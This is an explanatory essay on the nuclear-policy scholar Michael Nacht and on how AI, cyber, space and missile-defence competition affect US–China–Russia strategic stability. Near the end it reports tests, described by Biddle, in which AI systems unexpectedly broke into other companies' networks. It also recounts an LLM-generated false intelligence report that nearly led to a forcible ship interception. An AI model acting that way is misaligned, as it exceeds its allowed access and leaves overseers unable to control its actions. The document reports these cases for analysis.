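# Michael Nacht on AI, emerging technologies and nuclear stability

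## Who is Michael Nacht, and what is strategic stability?

Michael Nacht is an American scholar of nuclear weapons policy at the University of California, Berkeley, who has twice held senior posts in the US government. His main subject is how countries that could destroy each other with nuclear weapons avoid doing so. In his later work he also examines how newer technologies affect nuclear relations among the United States, China and Russia. He writes chiefly about cyber weapons, space weapons and missile defence, with some remarks on artificial intelligence (AI). He wants to preserve what specialists call strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for new weapons in peacetime.

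### From missile engineering to the Pentagon

Nacht began as an engineer. He studied aeronautics and astronautics at New York University and worked on missile aerodynamics for NASA before earning a doctorate in political science at Columbia, according to the White House biography that Inside Defense published when President Obama nominated him in 2009. He then spent about a decade at Harvard, where he was a founding co-editor of the journal *International Security*, and was dean of the University of Maryland's School of Public Affairs from 1986 to 1994.

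His first senior government post was at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. From 1994 to 1997 he led its work on nuclear reduction talks with Russia and opened nuclear arms control talks with China. He attended four summits with the Russian president Boris Yeltsin and one with the Chinese president Jiang Zemin. A footnote in *Strategic Competition in China-US Relations* (2018), which Nacht wrote with Sarah Laderman and Julie Beeston, describes a trip that one of the three made to Beijing with Defense Secretary William Perry in October 1994. This was almost certainly Nacht, since Laderman and Beeston had only recently finished their degrees in 2018. Perry asked for help in breaking a deadlock with North Korea over its nuclear programme, and his hosts denied having any influence there. A few days later the North Korean negotiators changed their position. Nacht and his co-authors infer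 that China may turn down a request and later act on it anyway if that suits its interests. The evidence is thin, since the footnote contains nothing about what passed between Beijing and Pyongyang, but the inference fits the value Nacht places on talking to China even when the talks seem to achieve nothing.

Nacht was dean of Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy from 1998 to 2008. The Senate then confirmed him unanimously as assistant secretary of defense for global strategic affairs, a post he held from 2009 to 2010. The fullest public account of that job is a biography from about 2011 by the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), on whose council he sat. It credits him with a key role in these policies:

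- the Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out what US nuclear weapons are for
- the Ballistic Missile Defense Review
- the Defense Department's cyber strategy
- the National Space Policy
- methods to counter the spread of weapons of mass destruction

He also chaired the High Level Group, which shapes NATO's nuclear weapons policy. A biography of this kind is decent evidence of which issues came to him, weaker evidence of how much he shaped each policy, and no evidence of which side he took in internal debates.

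Nacht's portfolio there combined nuclear weapons, missile defence, space and cyber policy, and his later writing treats them as parts of one problem. The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review made strategic stability the organising idea of US nuclear policy toward China and called for sustained official talks about it. Nacht helped to write that policy, and he was partly defending it when he defended strategic stability in 2018.

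His best-known later work came out of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory for which he had long been a consultant. Its Center for Global Security Research published the China monograph in October 2018. Brad Roberts, the center's director, writes in the preface that he and his colleagues asked Nacht to do the study, and that Nacht then enlisted two of the center's research fellows, Laderman and Beeston, who "played a significant role in writing the report." Nacht therefore put his name to the views in it, though he may not have drafted every passage.

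Nacht was Schneider Chair Emeritus and Professor of the Graduate School at Berkeley by May 2023, when the Commonwealth Club's *The State of Global Security* (2023) announced a public conversation with him. Berkeley gives the second title to retired faculty who remain active.

### How nuclear deterrence can be stable or unstable

A country that fears a surprise nuclear attack can deter it with its own nuclear weapons only if enough of them would survive, receive a launch order and reach their targets. This ability to retaliate after an attack is called a second-strike capability. It depends on how many warheads would reach their targets, which may be far fewer than the country has.

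Suppose a hypothetical country has 100 missiles with one warhead each. An attacker can destroy 90 percent of them on the ground, and its missile defences can stop 80 percent of the rest. Only 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 warheads would get through in retaliation, compared with 10 without the defences and 20 without the first strike. Because the effects of the first strike and the defences multiply, a rival with a small force may find even a purely defensive system threatening.

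China was such a rival when Nacht wrote. He and his colleagues cite US government estimates from 2017 and 2018 that China had 75 to 100 intercontinental missiles and a warhead stockpile in the low hundreds. They judge that Beijing was satisfied if a few warheads could reach US targets even after a preemptive attack. They report that Chinese analysts worried that American non-nuclear weapons could destroy missiles on the ground and American defences could intercept the survivors, as in the example above.

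If both sides have a secure second strike, each can do unacceptable nuclear damage to the other no matter who shoots first. Many Cold War strategists concluded that this mutual vulnerability was safer than a world in which one side could protect itself.

Suppose a leader in a crisis thinks there is a probability *p* that the enemy is about to attack. Let *S* be the damage if the enemy strikes first, and *F* the damage from the enemy's retaliation if the leader strikes first. The expected damage is *p* × *S* from waiting and *F* from attacking, so attacking looks better once *p* is greater than *F*/*S*. When both forces are secure, *F* is almost as large as *S*. If *F* is 90 and *S* is 100, the leader would need to be more than 90 percent sure that an attack was coming. But if a first strike could nearly disarm the enemy and reduce *F* to 10, a suspicion of just over 10 percent would be enough.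 The enemy can make the same calculation, and each side knows that the other can, so each side's suspicion increases the other's.

The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies in the *Texas National Security Review* starts from a similar definition, in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. It then challenges the assumption that leaders act rationally, arguing that new weapons leave them less time to decide and that people short of time fall back on mental shortcuts. If that is right, secure forces are necessary for stability but may not be sufficient.

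The peacetime half of the definition relates to what the political scientist Robert Jervis described as a security dilemma, in which a country that arms itself to feel safer may end up less safe because others see its new strength as a threat and respond. Nacht and colleagues saw this between the United States and China in 2018. They thought American missile defences and conventional strike weapons had clearly influenced Chinese nuclear modernization, but that the link was loose and no arms race was yet under way.

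The two halves can conflict. When China puts missiles on trucks and submarines, they become harder to destroy, which should make a crisis calmer, but American planners see a build-up. Nacht and his colleagues are openly ambivalent about the result. They argue that a stable balance requires China to trust its deterrent, but that this trust might embolden it in a confrontation below the nuclear level. Theorists call this worry the stability–instability paradox, in which rivals who feel safe from nuclear war may feel freer to fight in other ways.

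### How things go wrong

Deterrence also depends on information and orders getting through. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders detect an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. It can fail for absurd reasons. The *Introduction* retells a story from Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*, in which a bear set off the intruder alarm at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Alerts spread to other bases in the region, and at an airfield in Wisconsin the alarm announcing the start of war sounded by mistake. An officer there caught the error before nuclear-armed interceptor aircraft took off.

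Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, or of the systems that support them, so that an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. For example, a satellite that warns of conventional missile launches may also warn of nuclear ones. If a country in a regional war disables such a satellite to protect its own conventional missiles, the satellite's owner also loses part of its nuclear warning and cannot easily tell whether that was the purpose.

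Such misreading can lead to inadvertent escalation, in which deliberate acts widen or worsen a conflict in a way neither side intended. Nacht and colleagues give the example of a border clash in March 1969, when Chinese troops killed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao Island to deter future Soviet provocations. Moscow retaliated, and after more skirmishes it threatened nuclear strikes on China's nuclear facilities unless Beijing negotiated. The Chinese leadership had not considered nuclear threats when it began the operation, and at first it dismissed them. It took them seriously only after the United States publicised Soviet inquiries about how other countries would react to such a strike. China then put its small nuclear force on full alert and agreed to talks. Nacht and colleagues acknowledge that the Soviet threat worked, but their point is that an attack meant to deter provocations had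 led, within months, to a nuclear alert that nobody in Beijing had planned for.

### Russia, China and the question Washington would not answer

Mutual vulnerability can be a physical fact, and governments can also acknowledge it. Nacht and colleagues write that the United States accepted mutual vulnerability with Russia and affirmed it in a series of arms control agreements. The clearest case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which tightly limited each side's missile defences and so left each open to the other's retaliation. President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002, and China feared that the missile defences he then pursued would undermine its own deterrent.

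Even with Russia, acceptance was limited. The *Introduction* cites the historian Francis Gavin, who argues that the United States never truly accepted that an adversary's nuclear weapons should deter it, and that its Cold War planners kept looking for ways to make a nuclear war winnable. The war plans were inconsistent with the treaties, but the treaties still gave Moscow something in writing that Beijing had no equivalent of.

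The United States rejected mutual vulnerability with states such as North Korea, but on China it had, in the monograph's phrase, "chosen not to choose." Every administration since the Cold War had decided against undermining strategic stability with China while also pursuing missile defence of the American homeland. None had said whether it accepted mutual vulnerability with China, although Chinese officials regularly asked.

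Nacht and colleagues think Washington's answer matters even if China can retaliate anyway, because Chinese fears are about the future. They argue that Beijing takes American silence to mean Washington might still try to neutralise China's deterrent and return to its position in the 1950s, when it could threaten China with nuclear attack at little risk to itself. China therefore hedges by building up and diversifying its forces. But formally accepting China's deterrent could worry US allies in Asia, who might take it as a sign that Washington would not risk its own cities for them. Nacht and colleagues conclude that refusing to answer has been unhelpful, although they also reject simply adopting China's terms, which include a mutual pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

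The Chinese and American governments mean somewhat different things by stability. The monograph draws on the Chinese scholar Li Bin, who argues that Chinese thinkers see strategic stability as a product of political trust and respect, while Americans look for transparency about weapons. The Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, also covers compellence, the use of threats to make an opponent change course. An American official who calls a weapon a deterrent may therefore sound more aggressive in Chinese than he intends.

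According to a former senior official cited in the monograph, neither side raised nuclear weapons at any meeting between President Obama and China's head of state from 2009 to 2015. Beijing preferred unofficial talks and turned down an official dialogue on strategic stability, so by 2018 each government had still not answered an important question from the other.

### What he has written

A biography in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, written after December 2021, credits Nacht with six books and more than 80 journal articles and book chapters. His major early book is *The Age of Vulnerability: Threats to the Nuclear Stalemate* (1985), which he wrote alone. The most recent book the biography lists is *Nuclear Security: The Nexus Among Science, Technology, and Policy* (2021), with Michael Frank and Stan Prussin.

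Nacht's two texts most relevant to new technology both date from 2018. *Strategic Latency: Red, White, and Blue*, which he edited with Zachary Davis, is about emerging technologies that could shift the balance of power. Its chapters are by different writers, so only some of its claims are Nacht's. The other text is the China monograph he wrote with Laderman and Beeston, which deals mostly with Chinese strategy, possible military flashpoints and US policy.

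Very little of this is about AI. The 118-page monograph has two paragraphs on the subject, which cover China's ambition to lead the field and the military uses of unmanned craft but do not mention nuclear weapons. Both 2018 texts came out four years before ChatGPT.

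## Does Nacht think AI changes the nuclear balance?

In his signed work, Nacht has never claimed that AI by itself changes the nuclear balance. He came closest to a verdict in *Strategic Latency*, a volume he edited with Zachary Davis, a proliferation specialist at Livermore. Davis and Nacht (2018) reported that their group of experts was divided over whether AI was a strategic "game changer" and did not say which side they were on. The group agreed that AI could create important new capabilities in combination with other technologies. Davis and Nacht also thought that people, more than machines, would determine the outcome.

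### What strategic latency means

The term is older than Nacht's work on it. Davis (2011), in *Strategic Latency and World Order*, used it to describe technologies that could give a military or economic advantage but remain untapped. He wanted to know why states so often leave them unused. Scores of countries ran nuclear reactors, but only nine had built nuclear weapons, and Sweden, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil had come close and pulled back. The United States and the Soviet Union both tried to make weapons out of mind-altering drugs and gave up. Davis concluded that access to technology was rarely the main obstacle, and that a capability tends to go unused until political forces combine to make someone want to use it as a weapon.

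In 2014, Nacht edited a book on strategic latency with Davis and Ronald Lehman, a former head of the US arms control agency. By then the term's meaning had changed. A chapter in the 2018 volume quotes the 2014 book as defining strategic latency as the inherent potential of technologies to significantly shift the military or economic balance of power, whether or not anyone has tapped it. When Nacht spoke on a panel about the book in July 2014, Diplomatic Courier's *Emerging Technologies, Strategic Latency, and China’s Rapid Rush towards Innovation* (2014) quoted a narrower definition from it, covering only "game-changing threats" to national security.

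AI was not yet central to the volume. It focused on 3D printing, lasers and robotics, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Laboratory publishes national security book*.

The 2018 volume was much broader, with 18 chapters in three parts. Red covers what foreign adversaries might do with new technology and how intelligence agencies could warn of it. White covers the political, historical and commercial context. Blue covers how the United States could use technology for its own security. This scheme separates questions that are easy to confuse. For example, a drone swarm might be a serious threat in Chinese hands and still be a poor purchase for the Pentagon.

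The contributors disagreed about AI. In the Red part, the futurist James Canton suggested that it could revolutionise intelligence and strategic warning. In the White part, Joseph Pilat argued that few if any current technologies could match the effect of nuclear weapons. In their summary of his chapter, Davis and Nacht note that neither AI nor cyberattacks would count as truly strategic weapons by that standard. Neither view can simply be credited to Nacht, although he and Davis returned to Pilat's comparison in their conclusion.

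### What Davis and Nacht wrote themselves

Davis and Nacht wrote the introduction and two chapters. The introduction surveys hopes and fears about technology, including warnings by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk that humans might lose control of their machines. Military leaders had promised to keep humans "in the loop", which usually means that a person must approve an action before a machine carries it out. Davis and Nacht question whether that promise would hold by asking what happens if the machines determine that they know better than their creators. They leave the question open and don't predict that the promise would fail. They also report that some AI optimists dismissed such warnings as alarmist.

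Davis and Nacht are more definite in their chapter on terrorism, which considers whether new technologies would let terrorists achieve strategic effects. They count an effect as strategic only if the damage significantly shifts the balance of power, which excludes costly but temporary disruption. They doubt that 3D printing offers a shortcut to a nuclear bomb, because terrorists would still need weapons-grade material. They see small chemical reactors as useful to terrorists but not transformative. A radiological "dirty bomb" could do great economic damage and still not meet their definition.

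The list does not include AI itself. The nearest entry is drones and other autonomous vehicles, which Davis and Nacht call a major development in warfare between states. They question whether drones could carry enough chemical, biological or radiological material to have strategic effects, and whether terrorist groups have the command systems to use swarms as strategic weapons. They conclude that a working nuclear bomb is in a class of its own and reserve judgment on biology.

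Davis and Nacht are cautious partly because many earlier warnings proved exaggerated. They cite one from 2008, when a commission set up by Congress warned that, without urgent action, a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was more likely than not by the end of 2013. They expected terrorists to adapt cheap and familiar tools, and they advised governments to focus on the people because "chasing technology is a losing strategy."

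Davis and Nacht discuss AI mainly in the closing chapter. Some contributors ranked it near the top of all strategically latent technologies, while others doubted that the reliable data needed to make predictions, or to operate dependably, were available. Davis and Nacht don't say who held each view or how many did. They do say how the group split on the broader question of whether technology drives world events. The technologists tended to give technology more causal weight, while the social scientists were uneasy about the lack of data, "but speculated nonetheless."

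Part of the doubt about data is less convincing now. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Prediction in a nuclear crisis is harder because there have been few such crises and never a nuclear exchange, so a model has little to learn from, however much peacetime data it has. Better models do not remove that difficulty, though they may reason better from the little evidence available.

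### Swarms and the atomic bomb

The group agreed on convergence, the combination of several technologies into a capability that none offers alone. Davis and Nacht's example is a swarm of AI-controlled autonomous vehicles carrying unconventional weapons. AI software cannot carry a weapon by itself, and a large fleet of ordinary drones needs many operators and radio links that an enemy can jam. With AI on board, the vehicles could divide up targets and keep going when they lose contact with their base, and unconventional weapons would make each vehicle more dangerous.

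Davis and Nacht write that such a swarm might provide unprecedented advantages on the battlefield but still might not match the destructive power of the atomic bomb, a comparison they credit to Pilat. Most swarms would surely fall short of the bomb, because one nuclear weapon can destroy a city in a moment, while a swarm would have to deliver its damage in many small loads.

The editors define a strategic effect as a shift in the balance of power, but destructive power is the wrong measure of such a shift, as two examples from their own volume show. In the closing chapter, they discuss improvised roadside bombs in terms of strategic effects because the bombs proved a vexing answer to American technological superiority. Another contributor, Daniel Tapia-Jimenez, uses submarine-launched missiles as his historical case of a technology that changed the concept of deterrence. Those missiles mattered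 largely because submarines are hard to find, which made a second strike more secure, and not because they produced larger explosions. Technology that makes nuclear weapons easier to find can therefore change deterrence too.

### How AI could upset deterrence without a bigger explosion

A country with 100 missiles on trucks might face an attacker that destroys every missile it finds and has defences that stop 80 percent of the rest. If the attacker can find half the missiles, 50 survive and 10 get through. If AI helps it find 95 percent by combining satellite images, drone footage and intercepted signals, 5 survive and 1 gets through, even though nobody has built a more powerful weapon.

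AI might upset the nuclear balance even if it didn't work. The World Economic Forum (2018) published a version of this argument two months after Davis and Nacht's volume came out. If a system seemed to see everything, an adversary might conclude that it could lose its ability to strike back, and would then scramble to restore the balance by any means it could. Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation said in the article that autonomous systems "don't need to kill people to undermine stability."

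A fully disarming strike is still very hard. Even if an attacker had a 99 percent chance of finding each of the 100 missiles, and the chances were independent, the probability of finding all of them would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. In a November 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment asked whether a president would accept an AI system's claim to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A leader who trusted the system would risk losing cities if it was wrong, and nobody could test it under real conditions.

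Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive, but according to the published summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, they also think AI could spur arms races, encourage riskier nuclear postures and force dangerously short response times. A country that fears losing its missiles may build more of them or prepare to launch them on warning of an attack, before anyone can confirm that the attack is real.

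AI could also corrupt the information that leaders rely on. Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist in cyber policy, separates the dangers of a country's own AI from those of an adversary's. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) writes that an adversary might use AI to interfere with nuclear command and control, expose decision-makers to disinformation, or make nuclear forces less likely to survive. None of these uses requires an AI system to have authority over a launch.

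Bad information matters most when forces are vulnerable, because a weaker suspicion is then enough to make striking first look better. Suppose a false report raises a leader's suspicion of an enemy attack from 2 to 20 percent. If both sides have secure forces and the threshold for striking first is 90 percent, the leader should still wait. If one side could nearly disarm the other and the threshold is 10 percent, the same report makes striking first look better. Using AI to find missiles would therefore make it more dangerous for AI to misread warnings.

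### Less time to decide

Nacht appears to have made no public statement about AI, autonomy or shorter decision times since 2018. Others, including the editors of the 2026 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, have argued that new technology leaves leaders too little time to decide.

Slovic and Lin (2026) give a psychological version in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. They argue that current AI could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up spirals of escalation and flooding decision-makers with information. More data can leave leaders worse informed if they have no time to judge which reports to believe. This danger would remain even if a rule required humans to make every decision.

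AI could also give leaders more time. US early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that advances in AI could improve how such systems process, verify and present information. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so a few minutes saved on analysis would be valuable. Those minutes could make a crisis safer if commanders used them to check the warning, but commanders would lose that benefit if they planned to respond sooner instead.

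Some uses of AI in nuclear forces are much safer than others. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes lower-risk uses as ones with small stakes, clear criteria for success, time for a human to review the results, and a way to isolate them if they fail. Scheduling maintenance would probably meet these conditions. Judging whether a missile attack is under way would not, because the stakes are high and there would probably be too little time for review. Lin also thinks AI could strengthen human control of nuclear weapons in some settings, so a general ban on AI in nuclear systems could rule out useful safeguards.

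The Pentagon's work on AI for nuclear operations is, for now, "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, according to Scharre and Depp, though it continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. Davis's 2011 article would lead one to expect roughly this, since a capability can exist for some time before institutions want to use it. But a nuclear crisis can begin with conventional intelligence, where the Pentagon is adopting AI much faster.

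### Does human judgment settle the matter?

Davis and Nacht end their volume by claiming that people are "the independent variable", the factor that explains the outcome. They write that none of the disasters their group imagined would happen without identifiable human beings driving events. The Strategy Bridge's *Technology Innovation Is Great, But Strategy Is Better* likewise took the volume's main conclusion to be that strategy, culture and institutional change determine what technology means for security. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes a similar claim in its title.

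The claim is true, but human responsibility does not show that AI is less important. People also have to build, deploy and fire nuclear weapons, and Davis and Nacht still call those weapons game changers. AI's importance depends on whether it changes what people believe, what they can do and how long they have to think.

An incident from the spring of 2026 supports both sides. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, according to Lillis and Cohen's CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had generated the report with a large language model, and that the military quickly prepared to intercept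 the ship by force. Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That overstates the risk, since boarding a ship is several steps from nuclear war and Beijing could have chosen how to respond. The account also relies on CNN's unnamed sources. But the incident closely resembles the kind of failure Slovic and Lin describe. The model could not order anything, but a person asked it for an assessment and other people acted on the result.

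Davis and Nacht would presumably emphasize that officials caught the mistake. But catching it took time, and officials would have had less of it if the ship had been a missile already in flight. Human judgment is a good safeguard only if someone has a reason to doubt the machine and enough time to check it.

Their 2018 question about machines that know better than their creators also looks less remote. Biddle describes tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI systems unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks. He rejects the idea that this revealed bad intentions and compares the systems to a guided missile that veers off course after humans launch it. On that view, people still started the chain of events, as Davis and Nacht would insist, but did not choose the outcome.

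## How could competition in space, cyber and missile defence lead to nuclear war?

Nacht's main account of how a nuclear war might start begins with non-nuclear weapons. In the 2018 China monograph, Nacht and colleagues describe a cycle in which American missile defences and precise conventional weapons make China less sure that it could retaliate after an attack. China then builds more varied nuclear forces, and both countries develop space and cyber weapons to avoid falling behind. The risk is that in a crisis over Korea, Taiwan or the seas around China, the two governments could misjudge each other in more ways and start a nuclear war that neither wants.

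### The action–reaction cycle

China feared these two American capabilities most in combination. Nacht and colleagues cite a specialist on "prompt global strike", an American programme for hitting distant targets quickly with conventional weapons. She found that many Chinese analysts expected the programme to be more pervasive and threatening than a nuclear system. Their view makes some sense, since a president might order a conventional attack when he would never order a nuclear one.

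American officials replied that they were worried about North Korea and Iran. Chinese officials rejected this explanation and focused on what the equipment could do. When the United States planned to put THAAD, a regional missile defence system, in South Korea, China objected largely because its radar might be able to watch Chinese missile tests.

China responded by making its force harder to destroy and harder to intercept. By 2018 it had four submarines that could each carry up to twelve nuclear missiles, and it was putting several warheads on some of its silo-based missiles. To get past American defences, it was also working on decoys and studying hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre. Nacht and colleagues do not attribute all of this to the United States, because China also had to replace missiles based on 1960s technology and consider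 Russia and India. American restraint might therefore have slowed the build-up without stopping it.

China was also building the kind of missile defence it objected to. It tested an interceptor in 2010 and 2013, and was developing another to stop missiles with a range of 3,000 kilometres. Nacht and colleagues found little evidence that any idea of strategic stability guided China's strategy for the new technologies. Their own position has a similar tension, since they recommend more American missile defence in the region.

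In space and cyberspace, the cycle has no obvious stopping point. A country that wants to be able to retaliate can eventually have enough warheads, but two countries that each want to stay level or ahead can compete indefinitely. Nacht and colleagues warn about this competition, but they also call it "axiomatic" that the United States must maintain at least parity in both fields. They would welcome verifiable rules, but without such rules their advice helps keep the competition going.

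Russia might also join an all-out contest between the United States and China. Nacht and colleagues expect that such a contest would worsen tension with Russia, which would fear that either country might use its new weapons against it.

### Why a small arsenal feels the threat first

A hypothetical calculation, which does not come from Nacht, shows why China would worry before Russia did. Suppose a country has 100 warheads and an enemy strikes first. If 30 percent of the warheads survive, 80 percent of those receive their launch orders, and 50 percent of those get through the enemy's defences, then 12 arrive (100 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5). If better surveillance helps the attacker find more of the missiles, so that only 10 percent of the warheads survive, then 4 arrive.

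| Warheads before the attack | Arriving if 30% survive | Arriving if 10% survive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 4 |
| 600 | 72 | 24 |
| 1,500 | 180 | 60 |

Every force in the table loses two-thirds of its retaliation. Sixty warheads would still ruin any country, but an attacker expecting only 4 might hope to be lucky and face none.

The percentages also overstate how well the attacker could defend itself against the larger force, because interceptors run out. An attacker with 44 interceptors, the number the United States had in Alaska and California in 2018, could engage 11 warheads if it fired four at each. If 10 percent of each force survived, the small force would launch only 8 warheads, and the defences could in principle stop them all. The force of 1,500 would launch 120, and at least 109 would get through.

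### Satellites, networks and launch orders

Missile defence affects the last step of that calculation, while space and cyber weapons mostly affect the earlier ones. Satellites can help an attacker find missiles, and a cyberattack could stop launch orders from reaching the missiles that survive.

Nacht and colleagues describe Chinese military writings about destroying an enemy's command and communications networks early in a war to force it to give up. Citing the Pentagon, they add in a footnote that America's nuclear command network had become a top-priority target for Russia and China, but they don't discuss when either country might attack it. Even spying on the network could be dangerous, because access gained for espionage may also allow sabotage. Uribe, Apolis and colleagues consulted Nacht for *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019), a Sandia National Laboratories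 study. They point out that one side's defensive reconnaissance may look to the other like preparation for an attack, and that the victim of a cyberattack may not know whether the attacker intended all of its effects.

Space weapons are similarly ambiguous. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile in 2007. The United States says China carried out further anti-satellite tests in 2010, 2013 and 2014, but Nacht and colleagues note that these may have been missile defence tests. A rocket that can hit a warhead in space can often hit a satellite, so each country has reason to treat the other's defensive tests as offensive.

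Nacht and colleagues write that China wanted its own satellites partly for monitoring and warning, to make sure it could retaliate. Having more satellites also gave China more to lose. By December 2025 the Pentagon was reporting that Chinese satellites had greatly improved China's ability to track and target American forces, according to Breaking Defense (2025). In a war, American commanders would badly want to disable satellites that were guiding missiles toward their ships. Doing so would be dangerous if any of those satellites also gave China nuclear warning, which is a form of entanglement.

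Conventional and nuclear missiles can also be entangled. Nacht and colleagues thought that China might respond to fiercer competition by mixing its conventional and nuclear systems. According to a summary of the Pentagon's findings by Erickson (2025), a China specialist at the US Naval War College, China now has an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead, a version of the DF-27. It is close to the long-range conventional weapon that Chinese analysts feared from the United States. An American officer watching one in flight could not easily tell whether its warhead was conventional or nuclear.

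Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, worry that a government might attack nuclear forces with non-nuclear weapons because it expects the victim to hesitate before responding with nuclear ones. But they also observe that the war in Ukraine has involved hypersonic missiles, cyberattacks and satellite intelligence without nuclear escalation so far. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

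That is evidence against the more alarming predictions. It is weaker evidence about China in 2018, though, because Russia has thousands of warheads and losing some bombers did not threaten its ability to retaliate. A country with a hundred warheads might have reacted differently.

### Two ways to misjudge a crisis

Nacht and colleagues think the greatest risk of war comes from two kinds of miscalculation. In a crisis, a government may bet that the other side will back down, as China did when it attacked Soviet border guards in 1969. Once fighting has begun, a government may believe it must strike hard before the enemy does.

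The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–1996 began less violently, with a visit to the United States by Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, in June 1995. China took the visit as support for Taiwanese independence and fired test missiles into waters about 90 miles from Taiwan. Chinese leaders took the muted American reaction for indifference. In March 1996, just before Taiwan's presidential election, China held more exercises and fired missiles into waters less than 50 miles away. The United States then sent two aircraft carrier groups. American officials did not think China was about to invade, but they wanted to show their allies that the United States would come to their aid.

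Nobody fought, and Nacht and colleagues think both sides gained something. Washington reassured its allies and also became more careful about Taiwan, turning down a Taiwanese request for arms later that month. The longer-term effects were worse, because China concluded that the United States might really go to war over the island and invested in weapons to keep American forces at a distance. Its military doctrine also put more weight on preemptive action, on the theory that the first battle is decisive. The crisis grew out of the first kind of miscalculation and ended peacefully, but it made the second kind more likely in a future crisis.

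The case is also a limited guide to nuclear danger. In 1996, American officials could risk sending carriers partly because China had few ways to threaten them. The same move today would put the ships within range of a large Chinese missile force.

### Responding in a different domain

A government attacked in orbit or through a computer network has to decide whether to respond in the same domain or another. Cross-domain deterrence means using threats or defences in one domain to deter an attack in another. *Cross-Domain Deterrence in American Foreign Policy*, a 2019 book chapter by Nacht, Patricia Schuster and Eva Uribe, covers its history through cases including the Korean War, the Cuban Missile Crisis and Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment. According to the chapter's abstract, the United States generally kept at first to the domain where a crisis had started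 and moved into others only later.

If the pattern holds, it is mildly reassuring, because leaders would have time before a fight spreads. But the pattern rests on only a handful of crises and depends on how one classifies them. For example, President Kennedy answered the deployment of missiles in Cuba with a naval blockade, which could count as a move into a new domain or, because the missiles had arrived by sea, as a response in the same one.

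A cyber conflict may also be harder to confine to its own domain. Uribe and colleagues argue that the United States is more vulnerable to cyberattack than most or all of its adversaries because it depends more on digital systems. An American president might therefore prefer to answer a cyberattack with another weapon. Drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, they warn that moving a conflict into other domains may make escalation more likely.

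### Taiwan and China's larger arsenal

Nacht and colleagues thought a war over Taiwan could go nuclear but probably would not. China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first seemed firm to them. They reasoned that China regards Taiwan as its own territory and would not want to take over a place it had attacked with nuclear weapons. It also had many other options, including cyberattacks and naval force, and could withdraw and try again later if an attack went badly. They considered American nuclear use unlikely too, though perhaps not if Taiwan's existence was at stake. They report a contrary view from a Chinese general, who said that in the worst case China would have to "do the job at any cost."

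Most of these reasons still hold, because they do not depend on the size of anyone's arsenal. The weakest is that China could try again, since a leader who had started and lost a war over Taiwan might not expect to stay in power long enough to do so.

Their forecast of Chinese nuclear forces was much less accurate. They thought China was unlikely to increase its number of weapons dramatically. The Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile grew from the low 200s around 2020 to the low 600s in 2024, and that it is on course to pass 1,000 by 2030 (Erickson 2025). China remains well behind the United States and Russia, which have about 3,700 and 4,300 weapons respectively, according to Breaking Defense.

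Even the figure of 1,000 is uncertain. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) notes that Chinese production has slowed. But Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the Pentagon has a poor record of judging China's nuclear growth. He quotes the general then commanding US nuclear forces as saying that China had outpaced every previous estimate.

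Nacht and colleagues were more accurate about the kinds of weapons China would build. They thought the most likely dramatic change was the addition of a modern nuclear bomber force to China's missiles and submarines. The Pentagon now lists a ballistic missile launched from the H-6N bomber among China's fielded systems and considers it well suited to a low-yield nuclear warhead, according to The Washington Times (2025).

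The build-up fits their account of the cycle in one respect, because a government that feared for its deterrent would have good reason to expand. In the table above, a country with 600 warheads could still deliver 24 after its enemy's surveillance had improved, twice as many as a country with 100 could deliver before the improvement.

But other parts of the build-up suggest additional motives. The Pentagon says that China is developing warheads of less than 10 kilotons, less powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, so that it can launch limited nuclear counterstrikes against military targets and control escalation. A country that only wanted to get a few large warheads past American defences would have little need for such low-yield weapons.

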